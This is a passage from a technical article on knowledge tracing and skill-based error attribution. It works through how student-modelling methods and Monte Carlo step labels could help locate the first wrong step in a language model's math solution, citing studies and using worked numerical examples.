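The products add up to 0.485, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The chance that B is missing is (0.360 + 0.040) / 0.485 = 0.825, and the chance that A is missing is 0.080 / 0.485 = 0.165. The two chances add up to almost 1 only by coincidence, because both skills or neither may be missing.

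Later steps can change this diagnosis. If the student then correctly completes a step that requires only B, the chance that B is missing falls from 0.825 to 0.511, and the chance that A is missing rises from 0.165 to 0.281. The student has shown no new weakness in A, but its chance of being missing rises because B is now a less likely explanation for the earlier error.

In *Learner Modeling for Integration Skills*, Huang, Guerra-Hollstein and colleagues describe simpler approaches. One copies the student's response to every required skill and runs BKT on each separately, as if each skill were fully responsible for the response. Another, weakest knowledge tracing, lowers the mastery estimate after an error only for the skill with the lowest predicted chance of success, but raises the estimates for all required skills after a correct response. The two approaches give different mastery estimates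 for the same wrong step.

| Rule | A, from 0.90 | B, from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every skill fully responsible | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Weakest skill responsible | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| DINA | 0.84 | 0.18 |

The first rule cuts the estimate for A by about two fifths because of an error that probably had nothing to do with A. Such cuts can waste practice time. In *Avoiding problem selection thrashing with conjunctive knowledge tracing*, Koedinger, Pavlik and colleagues (2011) examined logs from a tutor that lowered its estimates of all the required skills uniformly after an error, and found what they call thrashing in its choice of problems. They then analyzed the same logs with a model in which success requires every skill jointly, and found that 441 of the 1,370 problems the tutor had assigned, about a third, may have been unnecessary. This estimate comes from past records, so a trial would be needed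 to show that students learn as much with fewer problems.

It is less clear that a conjunctive model, which requires all the skills, predicts responses better. *Comparing Two IRT Models for Conjunctive Skills* (Cen, Koedinger and Junker, 2008) tested such a model against one that adds up the skills' contributions. The conjunctive model did as well or better on simulated data but was not clearly better on a real assessment. Cen and colleagues concluded that the additive model in effect behaved like a conjunctive one. Two models can therefore predict equally well and still disagree about which skill caused an error.

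Software that logs each entry can use the place on the screen where an error occurred or the order of the student's actions, as well as whether the entry was right or wrong. In a comparison of four rules based on this kind of information, the two that combined location with timing predicted changes in students' error rates better than the two that used timing alone, and agreed more closely with human coders.

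The Q-matrix may omit a skill that a problem requires. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that students did much worse at writing the expression 800 − 40x for a two-step story problem than at writing 800 − y and 40x for two matching one-step problems. A student who fails only the two-step problem may have both component skills but be unable to combine them. DINA can't represent this unless the Q-matrix lists the combination as a separate skill, so it will either lower its estimate that the student has one of the component skills or attribute the failure to a slip. Huang and colleagues added combinations such as "summing numbers in a loop" to a model for a Java tutor, and report that it made better predictions and more useful recommendations than two simpler models.

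### From a failed skill to a wrong step

Ordinary tutoring software checks each line of a student's solution and passes the location of any error to the skill model, which infers the skill behind the error. A localiser has to find that location, and a skill estimate is of limited help.

Suppose the only record of the jacket solution is the wrong total of $108, and the student's earlier work suggests that B is weak. The Q-matrix lists B at steps 2 and 4, so either could be the wrong step. The skill estimate doesn't distinguish between them, whereas someone reading the solution would find the error at step 2. If the Q-matrix had only one row for the whole problem, as in many homework systems, the estimate would not point to any step.

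Solutions also vary in how many steps they combine on one line. A student who writes 80 × 1.25 × 1.08 = 108 has made the same mistake in a single line, and that line does not match any one row of the table. Before a skill model can help locate the error, a person or program has to work out which skills the line used.

### When the record fits several explanations

A model is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its parameters. In the jacket Q-matrix, the columns for A and B are identical. On steps that always require both skills, the chance of a right answer depends only on the chance that the student has both, which is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in the example. Mastery of 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B gives the same 0.45 and predicts the same share of errors, but under these figures the missing skill is A with probability 0.825. More records of the same kind would not help to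 decide between the two sets of figures.

In *Learning Curves for Problems with Multiple Knowledge Components*, van de Sande examined when the skills can be separated. His model has a parameter for the chance that students apply a given skill correctly at their first opportunity, another for their second, and so on. It multiplies these chances across all the skills a problem requires to get the chance of a right answer. He fits the parameters by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed responses most probable. In this model, a right answer means the student applied every skill correctly, but a wrong answer could be due to an error in any of them, so the calculation has to consider the skills jointly.

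Van de Sande tested the method on 100 simulated students who each completed 15 to 20 problems. Six problems required only skill A, six required only skill B and eight required both. The students solved the first eight, all single-skill problems, in a fixed order and the rest in random order. The method recovered the learning curves that had generated the data. It would fail if one skill always appeared with another over several problems and all the students solved the problems in nearly the same order, which he expects to be rare in practice. Because he used the same model to generate the data and to fit them, the test shows that the method works when the model is right, but not whether real students behave as the model assumes.

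BKT can have a similar problem even with one skill. It can be impossible to tell different parameters apart from only the share of students who answer correctly at each step, because a higher probability of guessing correctly can offset a lower prior probability of knowing the skill.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Learning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slip | 0.10 | 0.10 |
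| Guess | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Right at step 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Right at step 2 | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Right at step 3 | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Mastery after a right first step, before learning | 0.871 | 0.639 |

The two sets also predict the same share of right answers at every later step. A tutor that moved students on at a mastery of 0.85 would do so after one right answer under the first set but not under the second. The sets differ in their predictions for individual students' sequences. The first predicts that 50.8% of students get the first two steps right, and the second predicts 45.7%. Long sequences from many students can therefore favour one set, but a short record from a single solver will often be compatible with both.

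### Errors in program code

Assigning blame for errors in programming exercises is similar to doing so in a language model's solution, because students write freely and a program tests only the result. Shi, Schmucker and colleagues, in *The Knowledge Component Attribution Problem for Programming*, give the example of a program that should do one thing if an age is from 11 to 20 and another otherwise. One student joins the two limits with "or" instead of "and". Another writes the range correctly but swaps the two outcomes. Both programs fail the tests, but the students need different help.

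Shi and colleagues distinguish attribution, which is judging whether a particular piece of work applies a skill correctly, from knowledge tracing, which is estimating mastery from a series of those judgments. When each step uses one skill, the step's label is enough for attribution, but an open-ended program requires a separate method.

The researchers used programs from an introductory Java course and defined three skills that recurred across ten problems. "Between" is checking that a number lies in a range, "N Way" is handling several parallel conditions, and "2xN" comes up in problems such as one where a limit applies only on weekdays. Two of the researchers labelled the incorrect programs of ten students, agreeing with a kappa of 0.76, and one of them labelled the incorrect programs of 38 more students. They then trained a neural network called code2vec, which represents a program by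 paths through its grammatical structure, to predict whether an incorrect program had applied a given skill correctly.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen correct use of the skill above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The last column is for a network that saw no skill labels on incorrect programs. It learned from correct programs which skills each problem required, and the researchers then applied it to the incorrect ones.

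| Skill | Trained on expert labels | Trained on correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Between | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| N Way | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 2xN | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The results for the first two skills are encouraging for such a small set of labels, but 2xN was barely better than chance even with those labels. Simpler methods based on word frequencies scored below 0.5 on all three skills.

Two cases help explain the second column. One student had to check whether a sum lay between 10 and 19, and instead checked whether it equalled 10 or 19. The network trained on correct programs detected this error because the program contained no range. Another student used parallel conditions but nested them so that some inputs gave the wrong result. The same network gave a 99% probability that the skill was correct, because the usual structure was present. Training on correct programs helped the network detect missing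 elements more than misused ones.

A third student typed 400 where the limit was 40. Shi and colleagues consider this a typo that could count against Between but not against 2xN. The network trained on expert labels wrongly counted it against 2xN. A typo and a misunderstanding can look the same in a single program, which is why knowledge tracing bases its conclusions on several responses.

### Deep knowledge tracing

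Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces BKT's four probabilities with a recurrent neural network. At each step, the network receives the skill the student practised and whether the response was right. It updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and outputs the probability of a right response on each skill. A single network covers all the skills, so practice on one can affect predictions for another.

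Montero, Arora and colleagues, in *Does Deep Knowledge Tracing Model Interactions Among Skills?*, studied why DKT predicts better than BKT. Standard DKT uses one network for all skills and receives a student's responses in their original order. They compared it with a version that has a separate network for each skill, and with another that shares one network but receives each skill's responses as a separate sequence. The table gives the AUC for predicting right and wrong responses in three sets of student records.

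| Records | BKT | DKT, separate networks | DKT, shared network, separate sequences | Standard DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.630 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| KDD | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.764 | 0.818 |
| Woot Math | 0.727 | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.745 |

Much of the gain came from replacing BKT with a more flexible model of learning, before any information passed between skills. BKT assumes, for example, that a student is equally likely to learn at every opportunity, whereas a network can detect that students who do not learn early tend not to learn later. Combining the sequences then helped on the first two sets. Montero and colleagues suggest that success on one skill indicates a generally strong student, who will probably do well on others. This general estimate of ability helps predict errors but does little to identify which skill will cause them.

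The hidden state does not fill this gap. The networks that Montero and colleagues trained on all skills had 50 or 200 hidden units, and training only rewards accurate predictions. If two units swapped places along with all their connections, every prediction would stay the same, so no unit has to correspond to a particular skill. The outputs are labeled with skill names that people supplied with the data, but each output is a predicted chance of success, not a probability of mastery.

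These outputs can also move in the opposite direction to the student's performance. *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reproduces an example in which a student got the first three steps on a skill wrong, yet DKT predicted certain success on the third. The student then got three right while the predictions fell. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which checks only the prediction for the skill that comes up next. Its revised objective compares each skill's prediction with the student's next response on that skill, however much later it comes. The predictions became steadier on a fraction tutor with 14 skills, but the evidence is a visual comparison for one student. Both versions also predicted improvement in multiplication while the student was only adding fractions.

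Badran and Preisach tried to combine the two approaches by training a neural network to add new skill columns to the Q-matrix, based on patterns in students' responses. BKT predicted better with these columns on every dataset they tested. But the columns have no names, so a teacher who saw a low estimate for one of them would not know what to explain.

### Students' written solutions

Most knowledge tracing data record only whether an answer was right. *ConceptKT* (Kang, Tang and Yen, 2026) also links wrong steps to missing skills. It uses 4,048 written solutions by six students, with records that already identified the wrong equation in faulty solutions. Three experts in mathematics education then chose, from a list of 55 concepts, those that each problem required and those that the student seemed to lack. Their agreement on the missing concepts had a kappa of 0.63.

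In one problem, a student had to find how many 4-by-2-metre metal sheets are needed for a cube-shaped tank that holds a million litres. The student correctly converted the volume to 1,000 cubic metres, then wrote "1000 ÷ 8 = 25". The record marks this equation as the error and lists volume and area calculation as the missing concepts, because the student divided a volume by an area. The division is also wrong, since 1,000 ÷ 8 is 125, but the experts' label for the error type covers only the conceptual mistake.

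The dataset also shows how common slips can be. The students got 75.4% of the problems right. Of the wrong solutions, 54% contained what Kang and colleagues class as careless mistakes, or slips, and 46% showed a conceptual deficiency. But the careless mistakes include incorrect unit conversions and unfinished answers, and unit conversion is also one of the 55 concepts, so another team might have divided the errors differently.

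Kang and colleagues then gave language models a student's earlier solutions and a new problem, and asked them to predict whether the student would solve it and, if not, which concepts would be missing. They scored the predictions of missing concepts by computing F1 for each concept and averaging. The best result was 17.4 out of 100, from DeepSeek-R1 when it saw only earlier problems on the same concepts. The models did not see the student's solution to the new problem, so the score measures how well they forecast errors and is weak evidence of how well they would diagnose an error in a solution they could see. The test had only 405 problems, and if errors were as common there as in the whole dataset, about 46 of them involved a missing concept.

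The forecasts of right and wrong answers were also unimpressive. The best accuracy was 73.9%, while always predicting "right" would score 75.4% on the whole dataset. Kang and colleagues found that careless mistakes in a student's history could lead the models to wrongly infer a conceptual gap.

### Mastery labels from a language model

Expert labels on written work are expensive, and Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes*, had GPT-5 produce them instead. They call the task KT-PSP, for knowledge tracing with problem-solving processes. Their dataset contains 22,289 handwritten solutions by 1,343 students from a commercial learning platform. GPT-5 worked in three stages:

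1. It read the problem and wrote a list of indicators, such as recognising that a denominator must be odd.
2. It took the role of the student and answered each indicator from the written solution.
3. It marked each answer 1 or 0.

Park and colleagues scored each student on four kinds of proficiency, including conceptual understanding and procedural fluency, using the share of indicators marked 1. They then fed these scores into ten existing knowledge tracing models. The AUC rose for all ten, by between 0.001 and 0.020, and the rise was statistically significant for eight. The best model's AUC rose from 0.674 to 0.677. Adding the text of the solutions directly gave less consistent results. The machine labels therefore contain some information about future performance, but a gain this small does not show that they accurately describe what a student knows.

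Park and colleagues also had people rate 590 indicators from 50 solutions. The raters judged 55.8% to be appropriate and consistent with both the solution and the student's answer. The figure was 67.6% for solutions with right answers and 44.6% for those with wrong answers, so the indicators were less reliable for the solutions a teacher would most want to diagnose. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because GPT-5 wrote the indicators before it saw the student's work, and a wrong solution often departs from the expected path. The raters assessed the indicators rather than the 1s and 0s that GPT-5 assigned to them, so the accuracy of the final marks remains uncertain.

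Some of the instructions to GPT-5 probably make students look better than they are. In the second stage, GPT-5 may fill in a step that the student did not write if the step seems a reasonable inference, and the third stage treats this as the student's own answer. In the instructions' worked example, a student left two values blank, GPT-5 fills in the likely values while answering as the student, and the indicator gets a 1. Transcribing the handwriting carries a similar risk. After a first pass, GPT-5 corrected the transcript using the model answer. It was told to fix only transcription errors, but also to prefer the smallest edit that matched the reference material, so an unclear digit in a wrong calculation could easily become the right one. In a manual check of 100 transcripts, 15 had major errors, and Park and colleagues did not remove such cases from their experiments.

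Lenient labels distort a skill model in a way that is hard to detect from the labels alone. Suppose students have a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.20, as before, and a language model labels their steps. It accepts 30% of the wrong steps and rejects 5% of the right ones, at random. A student without the skill then gets a "right" label with probability

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.43.

A BKT model fitted to these labels would estimate a guess of 0.43, and no one could tell from the data whether the students guess often or the labeller is too generous. If the fitting succeeds, each "right" label at least raises the mastery estimate by less. One such label raises it from 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.87 if the labels were accurate. But if someone sets the guess at 0.20, assuming the labels are accurate, the mastery estimates will be too high.

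Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. A labeller that regularly overlooks missing cases in an argument would credit students with checking cases even when they hadn't, and more labels would only reduce the model's uncertainty around the wrong estimate. To correct for this, somebody has to compare the machine's labels with human ones for each skill, separately for right and wrong work.

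## Skill models applied to language models

A skill estimate alone could not distinguish step 2 of the jacket solution from step 4, because both steps need the same skills. It is more useful when combined with step labels. A solver's record provides an estimate of each step's chance of failing before anyone reads the solution, and if the labels are unreliable, that estimate can change which step looks most likely to be the first error.

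### Adding a skill estimate to noisy labels

Let qₜ be the probability that a solver gets step t right, given that every earlier step was right. For a step that needs one skill, q follows from the mastery p, the slip s and the guess g:

q = p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × g

If the probability of mastery is 0.75 and the slip and guess rates are both 0.10, the probability q of a correct step is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. The q's can replace PRM scores in the formula for the position of the first error, which gives step 2 a probability of q₁ × (1 − q₂). A PRM gets its scores by reading the solution, whereas the q's come from the solver's work on other problems, so they are a prior to be updated with the labels on the solution.

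Each q is conditional on the earlier steps being right. Steps 2 and 4 of the jacket solution both depend on knowing whether to add or subtract. If the probability of having mastered that skill is 0.75, a success at step 2 raises it to 0.96 and raises the chance of success at step 4 from 0.70 to 0.87. The q for step 4 should therefore be higher than the q for step 2, even though both steps use the same skills.

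Suppose a labeller marks each prefix as correct or wrong. If the first error is at step t, the prefixes that end before step t are correct and the rest are wrong. If the labeller's mistakes are independent, the probability of a set of labels is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. Multiplying this by the prior and dividing by the sum of these products over all cases gives the probability of each verdict.

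The following numbers are invented. The q's for the four jacket steps are 0.98, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.90. The labeller flags 80% of bad prefixes and 10% of good ones, and its four labels are correct, correct, wrong, wrong.

| First error | Skill prior | Chance of these labels | Result with equal priors | Result with skill prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.020 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
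| Step 2 | 0.294 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.1152 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Step 3 | 0.034 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.5184 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Step 4 | 0.065 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0648 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| No error | 0.587 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With equal priors on the five cases, step 3 is clearly the most likely to be the wrong step, because the labels change from correct to wrong there. With the skill prior, step 2 is the most likely. The labels favour step 3 over step 2 by 4.5 to 1, but the prior favours step 2 over step 3 by 8.6 to 1, so the combined odds are 1.9 to 1 for step 2.

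That lead depends on the skill estimate for step 2. If q₂ were above 0.82 instead of 0.70, step 3 would again be the most probable first error.

The result also weakens if the labeller's mistakes are correlated. A labeller that misses the wrong addition in the second prefix will probably miss it again in the third, which contains the same line. Suppose it flags the next prefix only 40% of the time after missing an error and 90% of the time after catching one, so that it still flags 80% of bad prefixes overall. If the first error is at step 2, the chance of these labels then falls from 0.1152 to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0648, because the labeller must miss the error and then catch it one line later. Step 3 now leads by 0.41 to 0.39.

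False alarms can persist too. If the labeller never withdraws a flag, the third label determines the fourth, which then adds no evidence. One false alarm would then explain both "wrong" labels, so "no error" becomes the most probable verdict at 0.40, and step 2 drops to 0.36. Anyone who knows that $108 is the wrong answer can rule out "no error", which makes step 2 the most probable again, at 0.60.

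### Skill profiles from benchmark answers

Using this method on a language model requires estimating the q's. In 2026, several groups published skill profiles of language models. They treated each language model as a student and each benchmark question as a test item, then fitted cognitive diagnosis models, which educational researchers use for examinations.

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 models on 903 hard problems from MATH. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text, then used the models' answers to revise the Q-matrix. With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, too many for the usual method of summing over all of them, so their algorithm estimates one profile for each model. In simulations where they knew the true profiles, the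 algorithm recovered the parameters accurately.

In a smaller study, *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models and used the estimates to predict whether the models would answer new questions correctly. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. The estimates were also fairly consistent between benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.66 for abilities that had more than ten questions in each. Estimates for abilities with fewer questions were unstable.

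*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 3,811 models, 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, and 100 skills. The researchers replaced DINA with a neural network, constrained so that more mastery of a skill never lowers the predicted chance of a right answer. They illustrate the profiles with two questions the network had not seen in training. One is a puzzle about people trading books, which requires following a sequence of events and keeping track of who holds what. The other is a writing task involving a word count and a dialogue in Urdu. The table gives the share of models that succeeded, grouped by their estimated skills.

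| Question | Both skills | First skill only | Second skill only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading books (events, objects) | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Writing task (word count, Urdu) | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

Models that lack either skill lose most of their chance of solving the book puzzle, roughly as DINA assumes. But DINA gives every model that lacks a required skill the same chance of guessing correctly, whereas the three groups lacking at least one skill succeed between 10% and 33% of the time. In the writing task, one skill is enough, so a Q-matrix that listed both as required would lead an analyst to attribute failures to a missing Urdu skill when they have some other cause.

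Models with both skills are probably stronger in general, so the 74% may partly reflect overall ability. To check for this across the whole dataset, Arda and colleagues measured how closely models' estimated mastery of each skill tracked their accuracy on new questions, after removing the effect of overall accuracy. The average correlation was 0.35, but it was still 0.22 when they shuffled which questions belonged to which skill. The 0.35 correlation fell to 0.135 when they removed the effect of accuracy on each benchmark, and to 0.021 when they did so for each of 38 subtasks, such as one type of logic puzzle. The skill estimates therefore added almost nothing to a record of which kinds of question a model usually gets right.

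They also set aside 200 models and predicted which new questions each would answer correctly. Using the same average profile for all 200 gave an AUC of 0.68, and using each model's own answers to 7,618 questions raised it only to 0.69. Nearly all of the predictive accuracy therefore came from the difficulty of the question, not the individual profile. If steps behave like questions, knowing that models in general often fail at a step like step 2 would help locate the error, but knowing which model wrote the solution would hardly help.

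All three studies record only whether the whole answer was right, so their profiles don't test whether steps behave like questions. The jacket solution would be a single zero in their data. A profile fitted to such data can predict that a model will get the problem wrong, and researchers can check how accurate that prediction is, but the profile can't show whether the model failed at step 2 or step 4.

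### Tagging steps with skills

A profile can supply a q for each step only if someone has recorded which skills the step needs. Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Sachan (2024), in *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing*, had a language model do this in three stages:

1. It writes a step-by-step solution to the problem.
2. It lists the skills that the solution requires.
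3. It matches each step with the skills it uses.

They developed the method to predict students' answers, and for that it is enough to tag a solution the language model wrote itself. A localiser has to tag the solution it is checking, which may use different steps. For example, a model's own solution to the jacket problem might start with 80 × 0.75 = 60, which corresponds to two steps in the faulty version.

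Wrong steps are also harder to tag than right ones, because the tag should name the skill that the step needed, but the text shows only what the solver did. A tagger could easily label "80 + 20 = 100" as addition and leave out the choice between adding and subtracting. If the solver adds reliably, q₂ might then be 0.95 instead of 0.70. With the labels and other q's from the invented example, the probability of a first error at step 2 falls from 0.55 to 0.13, while the probability for step 3 rises to 0.57. Step 3 then becomes the most likely location, although the error is at step 2.

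In *Towards Scalable Annotation of Math Word Problems*, Tan, Wei and Kim (2025) tested how reliably GPT-4o mini tags word problems with school mathematics standards. They compared its tags with those of experts who had practised until pairs of them agreed at least 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini was given each problem and its solution, and had to name the most appropriate standard from memory. Its answers matched the experts' on 13% to 28% of the problems from ASDiv, an elementary-school collection, and on 47% to 55% of those from GSM8K, depending on whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Asking for reasoning without examples raised agreement slightly on ASDiv but lowered it on GSM8K.

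Many of the mismatches were close. A common one on GSM8K was between a standard for multi-step word problems and one for word problems about quantities such as time and money. The jacket problem would fit both. When Tan and colleagues had the model describe the skills in words and then searched for the ten most similar standards, the experts' choice was among them for 87% of ASDiv problems and 82% of GSM8K problems. They suggest that a person could pick the right standard from such a list.

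Reviewers judge tags more favourably when they only have to accept or reject them. Arda and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o mini, showed 780 pairs of questions and skills to three people with engineering degrees. In 83.6% of the pairs, a majority agreed that the question required the skill. This test is more lenient than checking whether the tagger picks the same standard as an expert from over 200. It also cannot detect a skill that the tagger left out, which is the mistake that hid the error in the jacket example.

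The tags also depend on what the tagger reads. On 2,470 mathematics and science questions, the skill labels a model gave when shown a reference solution shared 37% of their wording with the labels it gave without one. Labels from two runs without the solution shared 73%. An automated judge had no overall preference between the labels given with and without the solution, so the difference does not mean that either set was wrong, but a step's q could depend on the tagging setup.

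In *K-STaR* (Li and Zhang, 2026), the solving model lists the pieces of knowledge a problem needs, such as "addition is used to combine regular pay and overtime pay", and marks each step of its solution with the piece it uses. The method keeps solutions that reach the right answer and scores each by how often its pieces of knowledge, and the transitions between them, recur in the other kept solutions, so an unusual step lowers the score. Training on the highest-scoring solutions brought Mistral-7B to 59.6% on GSM8K, compared with 57.1% for the strongest alternative tested, which used a PRM.

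These gains are in final answers, so they do not show that low scores fall on wrong steps. The tag records which knowledge the model cited, not whether the model applied it correctly. If the model cites "the discount changes the price", the step gets the same credit for 80 + 20 as for 80 − 20. A correct method also loses credit if it is uncommon.

### Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one

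Another way to connect skills with steps is to compare two attempts at the same problem and find where they diverge. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, do this in DiagEvo, a system in which one model writes practice questions and another learns to solve them. The questions have no answer key, so the system uses the most common answer among the solver's attempts instead. Another model compares a failed attempt with one that agrees with the common answer, finds the earliest difference in their reasoning, and describes the cause in general terms. The system groups these causes under skills and writes new questions that target the frequent ones.

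In one case, the solver was given the equation log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one included the check that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value. The diagnosing model recorded the cause as a missing check on the allowed values of x after an algebraic transformation. A later question tested the same weakness with the equation √(x + 6) = x. The solver accepted both 3 and −2 in an early attempt, but in a later one it tested −2 in the original equation and rejected it.

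The first step where two solutions differ may be correct in both. Two people could begin the jacket problem with "the discount is $20" and "the customer pays 75% of the price", which are both true. If the first person then adds the $20 to the price, the error is at step 2, but comparing the solutions could lead the diagnosing model to choose step 1. The model might recognise that the two openings are equivalent, but Wei and colleagues note that the comparison shows where solutions differ without verifying that either is correct.

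The common answer can also be wrong. The researchers checked it on 200 generated questions and found it correct for 75% after five rounds of training. When it is wrong, an attempt marked as failed may be correct, and the diagnosis then describes a strength as a weakness.

The system improves the solver. Qwen3-8B averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.5% when the system wrote questions without targeting recorded causes. Replacing the diagnosing model with one nearly sixty times as large added only one point. Either the small model already diagnosed well, or the training does not depend much on getting each diagnosis right. The benchmark gain does not show how often the diagnosing model identified the right step, because practice questions on checking a domain could help a solver even if the attempt that prompted them had failed for another reason.

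None of this work directly tests whether knowledge tracing can locate the wrong step in model-written solutions. Such a test could use the human labels in ProcessBench. Researchers would estimate the q's from a model's other solutions, combine them with noisy labels, and count how often the result matched the first error marked by the annotators. They would need to compare this method with one that uses equal priors and one that uses a prior based only on how often models in general fail at that kind of step, since the results for whole questions suggest that the general prior may do almost as well. ProcessBench averages about 280 solutions per model, which is little data for a list of 100 skills.

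Simulation could supply more data. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, split school algebra into 864 facts and procedures and gave each simulated student a probability of mastering each one. For every test question, they listed the required facts and procedures in order, then randomly drew success or failure for each one to decide which failed first. This amounts to sampling from the first-error prior, so the location of each simulated error is known. However, the errors come from the same assumptions that a skill-based localiser would make, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that it can locate errors in real solutions. In one of their questions, about fuel costs, two of the wrong options each follow from a single failed step, but the third requires two failures and so has no single location.

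### How far a model resembles a student

An and colleagues built their simulation because language models are bad at imitating weak students. They asked three models to answer 379 SAT algebra questions while playing students of different levels, including one who had barely learned algebra. All three scored between 96.8% and 100% at every level. Telling a model that it lacks a skill does not remove the skill, so role-played errors cannot replace a record of the model's own failures.

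Knowledge tracing was designed for learners whose skills change with practice. A language model's weights stay fixed while it writes, so the learning probability within a solution should be zero, and the mastery estimate should change only when a step provides new evidence. A model can use a rule it wrote a few lines earlier, but only while that text remains in its context.

The idea of learning applies better to a model that is being trained. DiagEvo updates the solver's weights between rounds and tracks each weakness over time. On questions about checking allowed values, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose from 48.2% to 65.6% and then to 75.0%, and the system marked the weakness as mastered. This share measures how consistent the solver's answers are, so it can also rise when the solver repeats the same wrong answer more often.

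A student who has mastered a skill should be able to use it in unfamiliar settings, apart from occasional slips. Language models' success seems to depend more on the setting. Arda and colleagues trained their network on three benchmarks and tested it on the other two, MuSR and IFEval. The AUC was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. Only 23% of IFEval's questions involved skills that were absent from the training questions. For most of the others, the network had estimates of the relevant skills and still made poor predictions. A q estimated on textbook exercises may therefore be wrong for the same operation inside a longer problem.

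The list of skills is also an assumption. People choose skills that make sense for teaching, but a model's failures may not group by those skills. Accurate predictions do not show that the list is right, because Arda and colleagues obtained almost the same AUC, between 0.716 and 0.721, with 50 to 500 skills. An alternative model with unnamed dimensions predicted new questions slightly better, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.72, but its dimensions changed completely each time the researchers retrained it. The estimates for the named skills had a correlation of 0.96 between runs, largely because the researchers fixed the Q-matrix in advance. This correlation shows that the estimates are repeatable, but it does not show that the skills exist in the models.

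Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe a model's reasoning as a random walk over a graph of skills. From this they derive known patterns, such as accuracy that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used. Many different graphs could produce the same average pattern, so the match with known patterns is weak evidence that the steps of any particular solution correspond to separate skills.

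The relations between skills also differ between model families. In each of five families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills where models that had mastered one had usually mastered the other, but not the reverse. Any two families shared only 9% to 31% of all the pairs found in either. A skill model fitted to Llama's answers may therefore be a poor guide to which skill Qwen lacks when it gets a step wrong.

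## Step labels from sampled continuations

The invented labeller in the jacket example had fixed, known error rates, but the error rates of real machine labels vary with the problem and with the model that produced them. The most common way to produce these labels is to have a model finish each partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A research group that has problems with known answers can label millions of steps this way, because nobody has to read them.

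### How rollouts become labels

Researchers call the method Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability by random sampling. It has four stages:

1. Divide a solution into prefixes, one ending at each step.
2. From each prefix, have a model (the completer) write N rollouts, which are continuations that run to a final answer.
3. Count the rollouts that reach the known answer. Call this number K.
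4. Turn K into a label. A soft label is the fraction K/N. A hard label is "correct" if K is at least 1 and "wrong" if K is 0.

The hard rule assumes that valid reasoning cannot lead from a false step to the right answer. Under that assumption, one successful rollout is enough to label a prefix correct, however many others fail.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) is the best-known dataset of this kind. A PRM trained on its hard labels supplied step-by-step rewards for reinforcement learning, which raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the PRM to choose among several solutions raised these figures to 89.1% and 43.5%. The labels help the model get more answers right, but these results do not show whether the individual steps are labelled correctly.

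The jacket problem shows how they can fail to do so. With eight rollouts from each prefix, the hypothetical step values given earlier would produce the following hard labels.

| Prefix ends at | Step value | Average successes in 8 | Chance of the label "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 7.2 | over 0.999 |
| Step 2 (the false step) | 0.60 | 4.8 | 0.999 |
| Step 3 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.570 |
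| Step 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The labels would mark step 4 as the first error in 57% of cases and step 3 in 43%. They would almost never mark step 2, because the model so often goes back and corrects the addition.

### Binary search for the first error

Sampling rollouts costs less than paying annotators but still takes a lot of compute. A 16-step solution with eight rollouts per step requires 128 continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of rollouts with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. It starts from a solution with a wrong final answer and samples rollouts from the midpoint. If any reach the correct answer, it looks for the error in the second half, and if none do, it looks in the first half. It repeats this within that half until a single step is left.

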